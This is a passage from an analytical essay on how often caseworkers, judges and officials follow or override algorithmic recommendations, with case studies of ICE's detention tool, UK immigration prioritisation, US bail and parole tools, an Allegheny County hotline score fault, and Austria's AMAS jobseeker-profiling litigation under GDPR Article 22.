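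An ordinary log would contain only the 85 refusals, which wouldn't show whether caseworkers followed the software because it informed them or because they feared blame for departing from it. To separate the two, an auditor could ask caseworkers to estimate, in confidence, how likely each applicant was to be ineligible. If they refuse applicants they consider 30% likely to be ineligible when the software recommends refusal, but require more than 50% when it recommends nothing, then blame or some other consequence of departing from the recommendation is affecting their decisions. If they use the same threshold in both situations, the recommendation is affecting decisions by changing what caseworkers believe about the applicants.

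McLaughlin and Spiess prove that adherence never falls, and generally rises, as the extra penalty for a mistaken override grows. The effect is strongest in uncertain cases, because someone who is sure of the right answer doesn't expect to be blamed for a mistake. They also show that giving a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving none. One remedy they propose is to withhold the recommendation when the algorithm is unsure.

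Their model includes a penalty only for mistakes, but a caseworker may face a form or an awkward meeting even when her override is right. If every override carries this added burden, *k*, and there is no extra blame, the threshold becomes (*c*₁ − *k*) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). With the penalty for either mistake still set at 1, a *k* of 0.4 lowers the threshold to 30%. Once *k* exceeds 1, she follows even a recommendation that she knows is wrong. If staff accepted recommendations with obvious errors, the auditor should therefore suspect paperwork, supervisors or unread files before blame for mistakes.

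### The US immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 to help officers decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, explain that the tool uses database records and interview answers to rate each person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. It could originally recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of release on bond, or release, or it could leave the matter to a supervisor, who makes the final decision in every case.

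Vice, citing a 2015 government review, reports that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year and 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014. ICE then removed two of the tool's possible recommendations. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a statement to a federal court, found that the tool last recommended bond in ICE's New York office on 13 February 2015 and last recommended release there on 5 June 2017.

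The table covers people in New York whom the tool rated low risk on both measures. The figures for the two parts of 2017 come from subtracting earlier years from the totals in Hausman's declaration.

| Period | Cases | Release recommended | Released | Bond set | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from 7 January) | 151 | 56 | 62 | 23 | 66 (44%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 36 | 116 (35%) |
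| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 1 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 0 | 66 (58%) |
| 2017, to 5 June | 155 | 148 | 31 | 1 | 123 (79%) |
| 2017, from 6 June | 89 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 85 (96%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 158 (97%) |

Hausman told the court that the change in the tool's recommendations caused the change in final decisions. The table only partly supports this. In the first five months of 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 of 155 low-risk people, but ICE released only 31. Officers and supervisors therefore overrode at least 117 release recommendations, or 79%, before anyone altered the software. In 2018 the tool recommended detention for 19 of the 163 low-risk people and left the other 144 to a supervisor. Since ICE released only five of the 163, supervisors detained at least 139 of the 144 without a recommendation to do so. A policy or a shared preference for detention explains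 those detentions better than deference to the software does.

The national figures are better evidence that the tool itself had an effect. In the 2025 article, Hausman compares decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, even though the tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. An executive order from that January can't explain a sudden drop in June. But an instruction that managers sent out with the new software could explain it, and ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of the recommendation.

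Before the change, officers overrode well over half of release recommendations and almost no detention recommendations. If they had followed the tool because they thought it accurate, they should have been more willing to follow both kinds of recommendation. They may have already preferred detention, but that doesn't explain why releases halved when the software changed. Hausman suggests that the pattern might reflect officers' lack of independence, since officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. The records contain direct evidence of one pressure on officers, because supervisors became more likely to overrule those who ordered release against the tool's advice. Koulish and Evans conclude that ICE used the tool to legitimise detention instead of limiting it.

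According to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it had removed "release" from the tool's recommendations to bring ICE's processes into line with the executive order, which called for an end to releasing people while their cases were pending. The department had put a policy into the software, so officers who followed the tool were also following the policy.

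The department's inspector general later criticised ICE for overriding detention recommendations without good reasons. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining, an override rate of 3.5%. In a sample of 266 of those releases, 190 lacked sufficient justification. ICE agreed to write a formal policy on using the tool, and the inspector general particularly wanted it to cover how officers should justify overrides. Such a policy could improve the records but also make officers less willing to release people.

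ICE's New York office agreed in a 2022 settlement not to adopt a blanket "no-release" policy (Documented, *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities*, 2022). In 2025 a federal judge found that the office had breached the settlement. Newsday reports that from March 2022 to February 2025 it released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%. The judge ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the claimants' lawyers and extended the monitoring (The Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*).

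A broader policy now leaves officers with fewer decisions to make. In mid-2025, the administration took the position that anyone who entered the country without inspection must stay in detention without bond. A federal appeals court rejected that position, according to NYCLU's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Against Trump Administration’s New Mandatory Detention Policy*. The Supreme Court agreed on 1 October 2026 to hear a dispute over the policy, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026). If an officer cannot release someone, an outcome that matches the tool's recommendation is not evidence that the tool influenced it.

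### The UK immigration prioritisation tool

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff should consider next and for whom. Staff accept the recommendation if the action is appropriate and reject it if not.

Privacy International, a campaign group that has studied disclosed documents about IPIC, argues that accepting a recommendation takes much less work than examining it critically and rejecting it. It also reports that staff have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. A wrongful acceptance is therefore harder to correct than a wrongful rejection. The group asks what would stop officials with heavy targets and backlogs from approving whatever IPIC proposes.

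The Home Office had to answer similar concerns when someone complained to the ICO about a freedom of information request. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said it had no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject inappropriate ones. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. The department added that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this explanation, citing the redacted user guides.

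The two accounts are compatible on several points. An office with no target for acceptances can still have one for completed cases, which would favour whichever answer takes less time. Encouraging staff to reject recommendations has little effect if rejection takes longer and managers count only finished cases. Staff may use the separate casework entry as a second check, or they may copy the accepted action across without thinking. To find out, an auditor would need the time staff spend on each answer, the performance targets for each team, and the share of accepted recommendations that staff later decided not to carry out.

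Some of the documents for this inquiry are public. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* includes a training guide and redacted manuals for caseworkers and managers, so an investigator can start by comparing the steps for accepting a recommendation with those for rejecting one. The group filed the complaint on 18 August 2025. According to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group argues that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. In its 2024 notice, the ICO decided only whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, so the notice doesn't settle the complaint.

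### When discouraging overrides is good policy

An organisation may admit that it discourages overrides and argue, for example, that doing so makes decisions more consistent. The inspector general found that 10 of ICE's 25 field offices completed more than 90% of the required risk assessments while nine completed less than 75%, and HSToday reports that officers in areas such as Houston claimed that each office could "do things their way". Two people with the same history could therefore go through different procedures because they were arrested in different cities. A rule that limits overrides reduces such differences, provided that every office uses the tool.

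The other argument is that people often judge worse than the algorithm. Hausman cites evidence that algorithms may predict missed court dates and reoffending better than people do, and that judges often set a high bond despite a low predicted risk, particularly for Black defendants. A stricter rule might also have helped people detained in New York. If ICE had followed every release recommendation for low-risk people there in the first five months of 2017, it would have released at least 117 more of them.

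McLaughlin and Spiess's finding that extra blame makes decisions worse doesn't refute these arguments. In their main model, the decision-maker uses her knowledge well and, apart from wanting to avoid the extra blame, shares the organisation's aims. If a decision-maker is prejudiced or overconfident, a penalty for overriding the recommendation may prevent more bad overrides than good ones. Whether it does depends on the quality of the overrides, which requires separate evidence.

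Suppose the benefits office tightens its rule until 98 of the 100 recommended refusals take effect. Without the software, caseworkers would have refused only 45 of the 100, so the recommendation changed 53 of the 55 decisions that would otherwise have gone against it, or 96%. Suppose later checks also show that the caseworkers had been too trusting, and that 40 of those 53 applicants were ineligible. The office then avoided 40 wrongful payments but made 13 wrongful refusals, which is a good result if both mistakes are equally serious. The recommendation is also practically binding, because the rule works by stopping caseworkers from acting on their own view.

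The office can defend the rule on its results, but it can't easily argue both that the rule is necessary because its caseworkers judge badly and that their judgement decided the cases. If the law gives people extra rights when an algorithm decides, the 13 wrongly refused applicants would benefit most from them, because the office has discouraged its staff from correcting the mistake.

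## Checking whether overrides reflect real judgement

An override rate shows how many recommendations staff reject, but not which ones. Whether overrides should be discouraged, or can be cited as proof of human control, depends on which ones staff reject.

### Four possible outcomes

If a decision has two possible answers and someone can later establish which was right, each case with a recommendation ends in one of four ways. The decision-maker follows correct advice, follows wrong advice, rejects wrong advice or rejects correct advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how these outcomes determine accuracy. The algorithm was right wherever the advice was correct, whether or not the person followed it. The final decision is right if she followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Subtracting the first from the second gives

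final accuracy − algorithm's accuracy = share of cases with wrong advice rejected − share of cases with correct advice rejected

Overrides therefore improve on the algorithm only if more than half of them are correct. In one of their examples, an algorithm is right in seven of ten cases and a person follows it in seven, an adherence rate of 70%. If she rejects the three wrong recommendations, all ten decisions are right, but if she rejects three correct ones, only four are.

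The table applies this to two benefits offices. Each handles 1,000 applications with software that is right in 900 of them, and caseworkers in each office override 50 recommendations. In the second office, they choose at random which recommendations to override, so they override correct and wrong ones at the same rate.

| | Office that corrects errors | Office that departs at random |
|---|---|---|
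| Correct recommendation followed | 890 | 855 |
| Wrong recommendation followed | 60 | 95 |
| Wrong recommendation rejected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct recommendation rejected | 10 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of wrong recommendations rejected | 40% | 5% |
| Share of correct recommendations rejected | 1% | 5% |
| Correct final decisions | 930 | 860 |

The software alone would have made 900 correct decisions, so the first office's overrides gained 30 and the second's lost 40.

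Staff can be good at spotting errors and still lower accuracy. Suppose a third office also overrides 50 recommendations, of which 20 were wrong. Its caseworkers reject 20% of wrong recommendations and only about 3% of correct ones, so they can tell the two apart to some extent. But they end up with 890 correct decisions, ten fewer than the software alone, because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. Whether the overrides were worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the 20 correct overrides kept eligible people from being refused and the 30 mistaken ones led to payments to people slightly over the income limit, the office might reasonably prefer its own results.

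An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had much the same result. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were a little better than chance at telling the two apart, but their final accuracy was only about 64%. Showing them more detailed advice and explanations raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, entirely because they followed the advice more often. They became no better at telling good advice from bad. An organisation that cites rising accuracy as proof of better human review should therefore show that staff reject a larger share of the wrong advice.

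To fill in all four rows, an auditor has to check decisions that matched the recommendation as well as overrides. If she reviews only the 50 overrides, she learns whether they helped but not how many errors caseworkers missed. In the first office, a random sample of 200 of the 950 matches would include about 13 of the 60 missed errors. Her reviewers should decide each case without seeing the software's recommendation or the caseworker's decision, or they may be swayed in the same way as the caseworker.

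*Beyond AI advice* leaves out baseline agreement by counting only cases where people initially disagreed with the advice, and it measures acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately. An office that runs a trial hiding some recommendations could make a similar comparison.

### Bail decisions in a large American city

At a benefits office, reviewers can reopen a refused application and work out whether the person qualified. Many decisions don't allow such a check. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses data on the PSA, the tool tested in Dane County, and reports that new crimes were more common after judges set cash bail than after they released people without it. This comparison doesn't show that the judges chose badly, because they may have set bail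 for the people most likely to reoffend, and nobody observed how the same people would have behaved under a different order.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. A tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else.

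Judges saw the tool's scores and recommendation, and the factors behind them. The report they received also contained information that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's race and gender, a description of the charges, and any warning from a pretrial officer that the defendant might harm someone. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they could override the tool for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The tool still influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

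The law required these judges to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, defined here as a missed court date or a new arrest. They could consider a fact about a defendant only if it bore on that risk. This narrow aim makes accuracy easier to define than in most settings. If two judges release the same share of defendants, the one whose released defendants commit less misconduct has made more accurate decisions.

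Holding the release rate fixed also separates skill from strictness. A judge who agrees with the tool about who is riskier, but wants to release fewer people than its designers did, will override many recommendations to release. Angelova and colleagues avoided counting this preference as an error by comparing each judge's results with those of using the tool's ranking to release the same share of defendants.

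That comparison requires the misconduct rate of people the tool would have released but the judge detained. The court's rota made it close to random which judge a defendant got within a given shift, so the judges dealt with similar people. If one judge had released everyone, her cases would show the misconduct rate for all defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. They then did the same for defendants below each of a series of risk scores. The tool recommended releasing a little over 80% of defendants, and the estimate for that group was 13.8%. Connecting these estimates gives a curve of the expected misconduct rate at any release rate if the tool decided whom to release.

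Suppose a judge releases a little over 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released miss court or get arrested again. If she had released the same number of people by following the tool's ranking, the rate would have been about 13.8%, so her departures from the ranking raised misconduct by about three percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than someone releasing the same share of defendants at random.

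The comparison with the tool is much more certain than the comparison with chance. The 90% has a standard error of 6.1 points, so its 95% interval starts at about 78%. The 69% has a standard error of 14.1 points, so its interval runs from about 41% to 97%. The researchers' observation that judges could have reduced misconduct by releasing everyone is also uncertain. It compares an actual rate of 15.9% with the estimated 14.7%, which has a standard error of one point, so the difference could be due to chance.

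The results don't seem to depend on which kinds of misconduct the judges cared about most. They were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. When the researchers weighted each kind by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. It is less clear whether the best 10% were merely lucky. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that 62 judges is a small sample and calls the evidence on what sets the best apart suggestive. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise, so luck can't explain all of the differences.

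The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar recorded histories. An auditor with only the override log could not have told the two groups apart. The groups differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

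### Overrides no better than chance

Judges who reject more than half of the recommendations to detain are clearly free to depart from the tool, and a court would find it hard to conclude that its output was decisive. But that freedom only helps a defendant whom the tool has misjudged if the judge is more likely to reject wrong recommendations than correct ones. In the benefits office that departs at random, an applicant whom the software recommends refusing has a 5% chance of getting the payment, whether or not they are eligible. The office could get the same results without reading any files, by reversing one recommendation in twenty at random.

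Overrides that do no better than chance are good evidence that the review achieved little, but much weaker evidence that nobody read the files. Angelova and colleagues found that the worse judges were much less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. A judge could read the whole report, think carefully about the address, and still do no better than chance. Her involvement might well be meaningful under the ICO's draft criteria, which concern her authority, training and attention to the relevant data.

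Accurate overrides are strong evidence that someone used judgement, and a few may be enough. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and a caseworker overrides five recommendations at random, there is less than a 1% chance that three or more of the five were wrong. Even a small number of overrides can therefore show that caseworkers read and understood the files in those cases, though not in the cases where they followed the recommendation.

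Following the tool more often doesn't necessarily improve results either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little. This pattern fits the fear of blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model better than it fits judges suddenly learning that the tool was right.

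### A software fault at a child maltreatment hotline

The most direct way to test whether people notice bad advice is to give them bad advice. Organisations can do this before launch by planting errors deliberately, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault introduced errors by accident. Staff at the county's child maltreatment hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, predicting how likely a child was to be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the screen also showed a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval if they decided not to investigate.

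The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the score staff should have seen and compared it with the one they were shown. The sample was 11,802 reports in which staff saw a score and were free to decide.

Staff investigated 66% of flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They also made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Most of the extra investigations seem to have been justified. When staff investigated an under-scored report in this range, the agency offered services to the family more than half of the time, compared with 15% for the other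 reports in the range.

The staff could make these decisions without detecting the fault. They had heard or read the original call, and they could open the county's records on the family, where the child welfare history was still correct. Someone who heard an alarming account and found a long history could decide to investigate regardless of the score. Many of the staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. The results therefore support giving reviewers the underlying evidence and time to read it. They provide little evidence about offices where caseworkers see only the score or have never made the decision without one.

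In a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the fault again in a different sample of 23,626 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The rates in the two papers differ, so they shouldn't be combined. They also warn that the fault did not affect reports at random. Even when their correct scores were the same, reports scored too low turned out to be riskier than reports scored correctly. Staff may therefore have investigated more of them because the families' situations were worse, not because the score looked wrong. Still, staff did not treat the under-scored reports as less urgent, as they would have if they had simply followed the screen.

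That evidence is fairly strong because the fault often made scores too low. Nearly 2,000 reports were missing a flag they should have had, and staff investigated them about as often as flagged reports. The test was milder than it sounds because most of these reports still had fairly high scores.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker, because the later sample contains only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services, but the sample is too small to be sure of either. If the 57% in the first paper comes from a similar number of reports, its margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, and the drop from 66% could be due to chance.

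The hotline study is good evidence that staff protected children whom the tool had scored too low, but it doesn't establish that they protected wrongly flagged families from investigation, which is the adverse outcome for a family. The flagged cases were also the ones in which staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool.

### Stricter and more lenient overrides on parole

In parole supervision, the direction of the override matters, as the direction of the error did at the hotline. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them. The agency's tool scores each person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10.

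The analysis covers the 8,352 people whose scores were next to one of the two cut-offs. Officers followed the recommendation for 74% of them, chose a stricter level for 15% and a more lenient one for 11%. After stricter overrides, the share of people arrested again within three years was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than when officers followed the tool, depending on which factors the researchers adjusted for. More lenient overrides had no statistically significant effect, with estimates ranging from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 1.5. Reporting only the overall override rate of 26% would hide this difference.

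The stricter overrides do not show that officers had spotted errors in the tool, because closer supervision may itself change what a parolee does, whereas keeping a defendant in jail removes the chance to see whether the tool was right about him. If closer supervision makes almost anyone less likely to reoffend, officers would get the same improvement by choosing parolees at random. The lenient overrides are better evidence of judgement. If supervision helps everyone, relaxing it should lead to more arrests. Arrests did not clearly rise, which suggests that officers relaxed supervision for people who didn't need it.

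Both readings assume that people who received overrides were otherwise comparable to those who did not, which is doubtful. Assamidanov and Powell say that officers were assigned to parolees at random, but their overrides were not random, and the main analysis only compares people with and without an override after adjusting for recorded differences. The researchers argue that officers are stricter with people they consider more dangerous, so the true benefit of strictness is probably larger than the estimate.

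Their own figures are consistent with the opposite conclusion. People whom officers supervised more strictly than the tool recommended had more convictions for violence than people for whom officers followed the tool, but they were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for felonies and drug offences. They may therefore have been less likely to be arrested again under any level of supervision. The estimated benefit also shrank from 7.4 to 5.2 points as the researchers adjusted for more differences. The bail study provides stronger evidence because it used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate unobserved outcomes.

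### When partly following good advice does harm

The four outcomes describe each recommendation separately, but some recommendations only make sense together. A person who follows one and rejects the next can do worse than if she had ignored both. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how this happens by modelling a person who makes a series of decisions. At each step, she follows the algorithm with probability θ and otherwise does what she has always done.

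The structure of their abstract example can also arise in a benefits office. Suppose caseworkers traditionally check an applicant's income papers, pay, and then close the file, and that this routine has a value of 100 per application. New software recommends paying at once and checking the papers a month later. That is worth 110 if caseworkers do both, because people in need get the money sooner. But if a caseworker pays at once and then closes the file out of habit, nobody checks the papers. Suppose the resulting overpayments and disputes reduce the value to zero.

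With probability 1 − θ, she rejects the first recommendation and keeps to the old routine. With probability θ², she follows both recommendations. The average value per application is therefore

100(1 − θ) + 110θ²

The value is 110 if she always follows the software and 100 if she never does. If she follows each recommendation 80% of the time, the value is about 90, because 16% of applications are paid without being checked. The office is better off with the software only if she follows each recommendation more than about 91% of the time.

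When caseworkers make a series of decisions, following good advice only some of the time can produce worse results than either the software or the old practice, because accepting the first recommendation can put a caseworker in a situation that her old habits don't fit. This can't happen with one-off cases. If caseworkers follow good advice in a random 80% of them, the average result lies between that of the software and that of the old practice.

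Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any adherence level strictly between zero and one, following the best possible advice only part of the time can do worse than existing practice by an arbitrarily large amount. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often such losses occur in real organisations. They also give an example in which partial adherence does better than both full adherence and the old practice, which is possible only when neither of those is the best available policy.

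One remedy is to choose recommendations with the expected level of adherence in mind. In the benefits office, if caseworkers are expected to follow 80% of the software's advice, it should recommend the old routine. Another remedy is to make sure caseworkers know which recommendations belong together. If they followed both recommendations or neither, any amount of adherence would improve on the old routine.

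A developer's estimate of the benefits under full adherence may therefore not apply to an office with an adherence rate of 80%. An auditor can also misjudge overrides by checking them one at a time. Closing the file after payment looks like ordinary practice, and she can see the harm only by following the application from start to finish.

### What accuracy adds to a finding that a recommendation is binding

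When a recommendation is practically binding, information about accuracy can show whether people gave up sound objections or mistaken ones.

Suppose again that a benefits office's software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Without it, caseworkers would have disagreed with 200 of the correct recommendations and 60 of the wrong ones. With it, they reject only 20 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The software has led them to drop 90% of their mistaken objections and 92% of their sound ones. Its recommendations are practically binding, and caseworkers drop their objections about as often when they are right as when they are wrong.

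In a second office with the same software, caseworkers also drop 180 of their 200 mistaken objections, but keep 50 of the 60 sound ones. Adherence is 93%, only a little lower than the first office's 97.5%, but these caseworkers defer selectively, as people with well-founded trust should.

The first office can still say that the software improved its decisions. Caseworkers would have got 760 cases right on their own and get 885 right with the software, although 55 of the 100 people with wrong recommendations would have received the right decision without it. This is a good reason to keep the software, but it doesn't rebut the claim that the software decides, because an accurate algorithm can still make an automated decision. In SCHUFA, the CJEU did not ask whether the score was accurate. An override made for a foolish reason is also still a human decision.

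Measuring accuracy also can't establish what a decision should achieve. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing which outcome to predict, and how to measure accuracy, involves value judgements. It discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges who had seen a risk assessment also considered other factors, including the defendant's age. If a judge gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because of his youth and he reoffends, a measure based on reoffending counts the override as a mistake, even if the law allowed her to consider his age. Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail decisions partly because the judges had a single lawful aim, and they warn that their method is harder to apply to sentencing or college admissions.

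*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal, and that people may want judges to keep the power to override when the data contain an error or the case is unusual. An override needed in one case in a thousand will barely affect average accuracy, but it may be the main protection for the person in that case.

An average doesn't show whether a particular override was justified. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who did worse than the tool, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify which ones. A defendant detained against the tool's advice could use the 90% figure to criticise how the city's judges as a group handle bail, but she would need evidence from her own case to show that her judge was wrong.

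## Arguing about adherence before a system is in use: the Austrian employment service

The adherence rates and estimates of influence discussed so far all describe decisions that people had already made. Regulators sometimes have to judge a system before anyone has made decisions with it. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), spent five years in a dispute of this kind over software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The data protection authority feared that advisers would routinely accept the results, while AMS insisted that they would decide for themselves. The courts had to rule even though compulsory use had never begun.

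### How AMAS sorted jobseekers

AMS began developing the software in 2016 and planned to make advisers use it from 1 January 2021. It called the software AMAS, a German abbreviation for "labour market opportunities assistance system". According to Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, AMAS used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health, care responsibilities, employment history and the regional job market.

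The software forecast each person's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and their chance of getting at least 180 days in the next two years. AMS (2019) explained the cut-offs in a letter to a digital rights group. Anyone with more than a 66% chance of reaching 90 days went into the high group, anyone with less than a 25% chance of reaching 180 days went into the low group, and everyone else went into the medium group. A few fixed rules took priority over the forecasts, such as one that stopped AMAS from placing anyone under 25 in the low group.

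Suppose a cook who has been out of work for a year gets forecasts of 12% and 20%, and AMAS puts her in the low group. She kept losing jobs because she had nowhere stable to live, but she has just found a flat. AMAS can't take this into account because it has no data on housing, motivation, addiction or debts. An adviser who learns about the flat in an interview can override AMAS and set her chances at medium.

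A person's group affected the help they could get, but not the amount of their unemployment benefit. AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to the Austrian ombud for equal treatment, describes plans for light support for the high group and more intensive advice for the medium group. People in the low group could choose between AMS's own offices and outside centres that offered at least twice as much support. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the low group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures but lost expensive specialised training. AMS's board wanted to exclude the high group from longer courses because it thought these would prolong their unemployment.

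Either a low or a high classification could therefore be an adverse recommendation. The cook loses out if she wants an expensive training course and AMAS puts her in the low group, as does someone who wants a long course if AMAS puts him in the high group. An auditor would have needed separate override rates for the two groups.

AMS's accuracy figures also suggest that adherence would have been high even with excellent advisers. According to the letter to the ombud, no more than 15 in 100 people with a low forecast reached the two-year target. Advisers who identified all 15 in advance and moved only those people to another group would still have followed 85 of the 100 low classifications.

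### The ban of August 2020

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, sent AMS a list of questions on 10 March 2020 and received the answers on 11 August, according to a ministerial reply published by the Austrian Parliament (2021). Five days later, the authority prohibited the use of AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then.

The authority objected mainly that no law specifically allowed this kind of profiling. It also argued that AMAS would produce automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It accepted that AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that the guidelines did not legally bind AMS and that nobody could review whether AMS followed them. The authority also said it could not rule out that some decisions would rest on the profiling alone, because consultations had become shorter and advisers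 might routinely adopt the calculated result.

"Cannot rule out" is a very low standard. In almost any large organisation, someone will occasionally accept a score without thinking, so a regulator that applied this standard consistently could ban nearly every system of this kind. The point about short consultations is better because it gives a reason to expect routine acceptance from many advisers. It would have been stronger with staffing figures comparing the time available for each interview with the time an adviser needs to form an independent view.

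*Arbeitsmarktchancen*, AMS's guidance for advisers dated 16 December 2019, answers the concern about time by saying that outside centres would take over intensive support for people with low chances, which would free advisers' time for the medium group. But the extra time would help only after the adviser has settled on a group, and the cook needs her adviser's time before that, while he can still correct her classification.

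### Two courts and two views of routine acceptance

AMS appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention. Under AMS's binding guidelines, advisers had to discuss the calculated chances with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and make the final decision themselves. AMS had also trained them not to accept the result without question. The court saw no reason to expect fully automated decisions under such clear rules.

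The court considered the case to be about whether the processing was lawful in itself, and treated the authority's fear of routine acceptance as a separate question. It declined to examine whether AMS did enough to prevent its staff from misusing the system, and added that the authority itself had assumed that AMS had taken appropriate internal precautions.

This separation makes sense for individual misconduct. A hospital's record system does not become unlawful because one nurse looks up a neighbour. But if most advisers accept most scores because they have no time to do otherwise, that is how the system works in practice, even if the manual describes it differently. On the court's approach, even a 100% adherence rate would have counted only as evidence of misuse, so no amount of data could have shown that the software was deciding.

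The data protection authority appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it, on 21 December 2023. The court rejected the authority's main objection, holding that existing employment law described AMS's task and the data it could use clearly enough. But it overturned the 2020 judgment because the lower court had applied the wrong test under Article 22.

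Under the correct test, set out in paragraph 79 of Verwaltungsgerichtshof, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the score plays the determining role in assigning people to groups and the assignment affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Paragraph 80 adds that the adviser's final say doesn't prevent this, since the lender also made the final decision in SCHUFA. The training and guidelines might show that advisers would not rely exclusively on AMAS, but they did not rule out AMAS being decisive.

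The Supreme Administrative Court thus applied the SCHUFA reasoning to an organisation that calculates and uses its own scores, even though no separate company produced them. This largely settles whether that reasoning can apply to in-house software at Austrian public bodies.

The court could not tell whether AMAS was decisive, because the lower court had made no findings about exactly how advisers would use the score, which other factors they would consider, or how much those factors would count (paragraph 81). The lower court therefore had to hold an oral hearing at which both sides could add facts (paragraph 87). The employment service law contained no provision allowing automated decisions, so if the score turned out to be decisive, AMS would have needed to find permission elsewhere.

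### The judgment of September 2025

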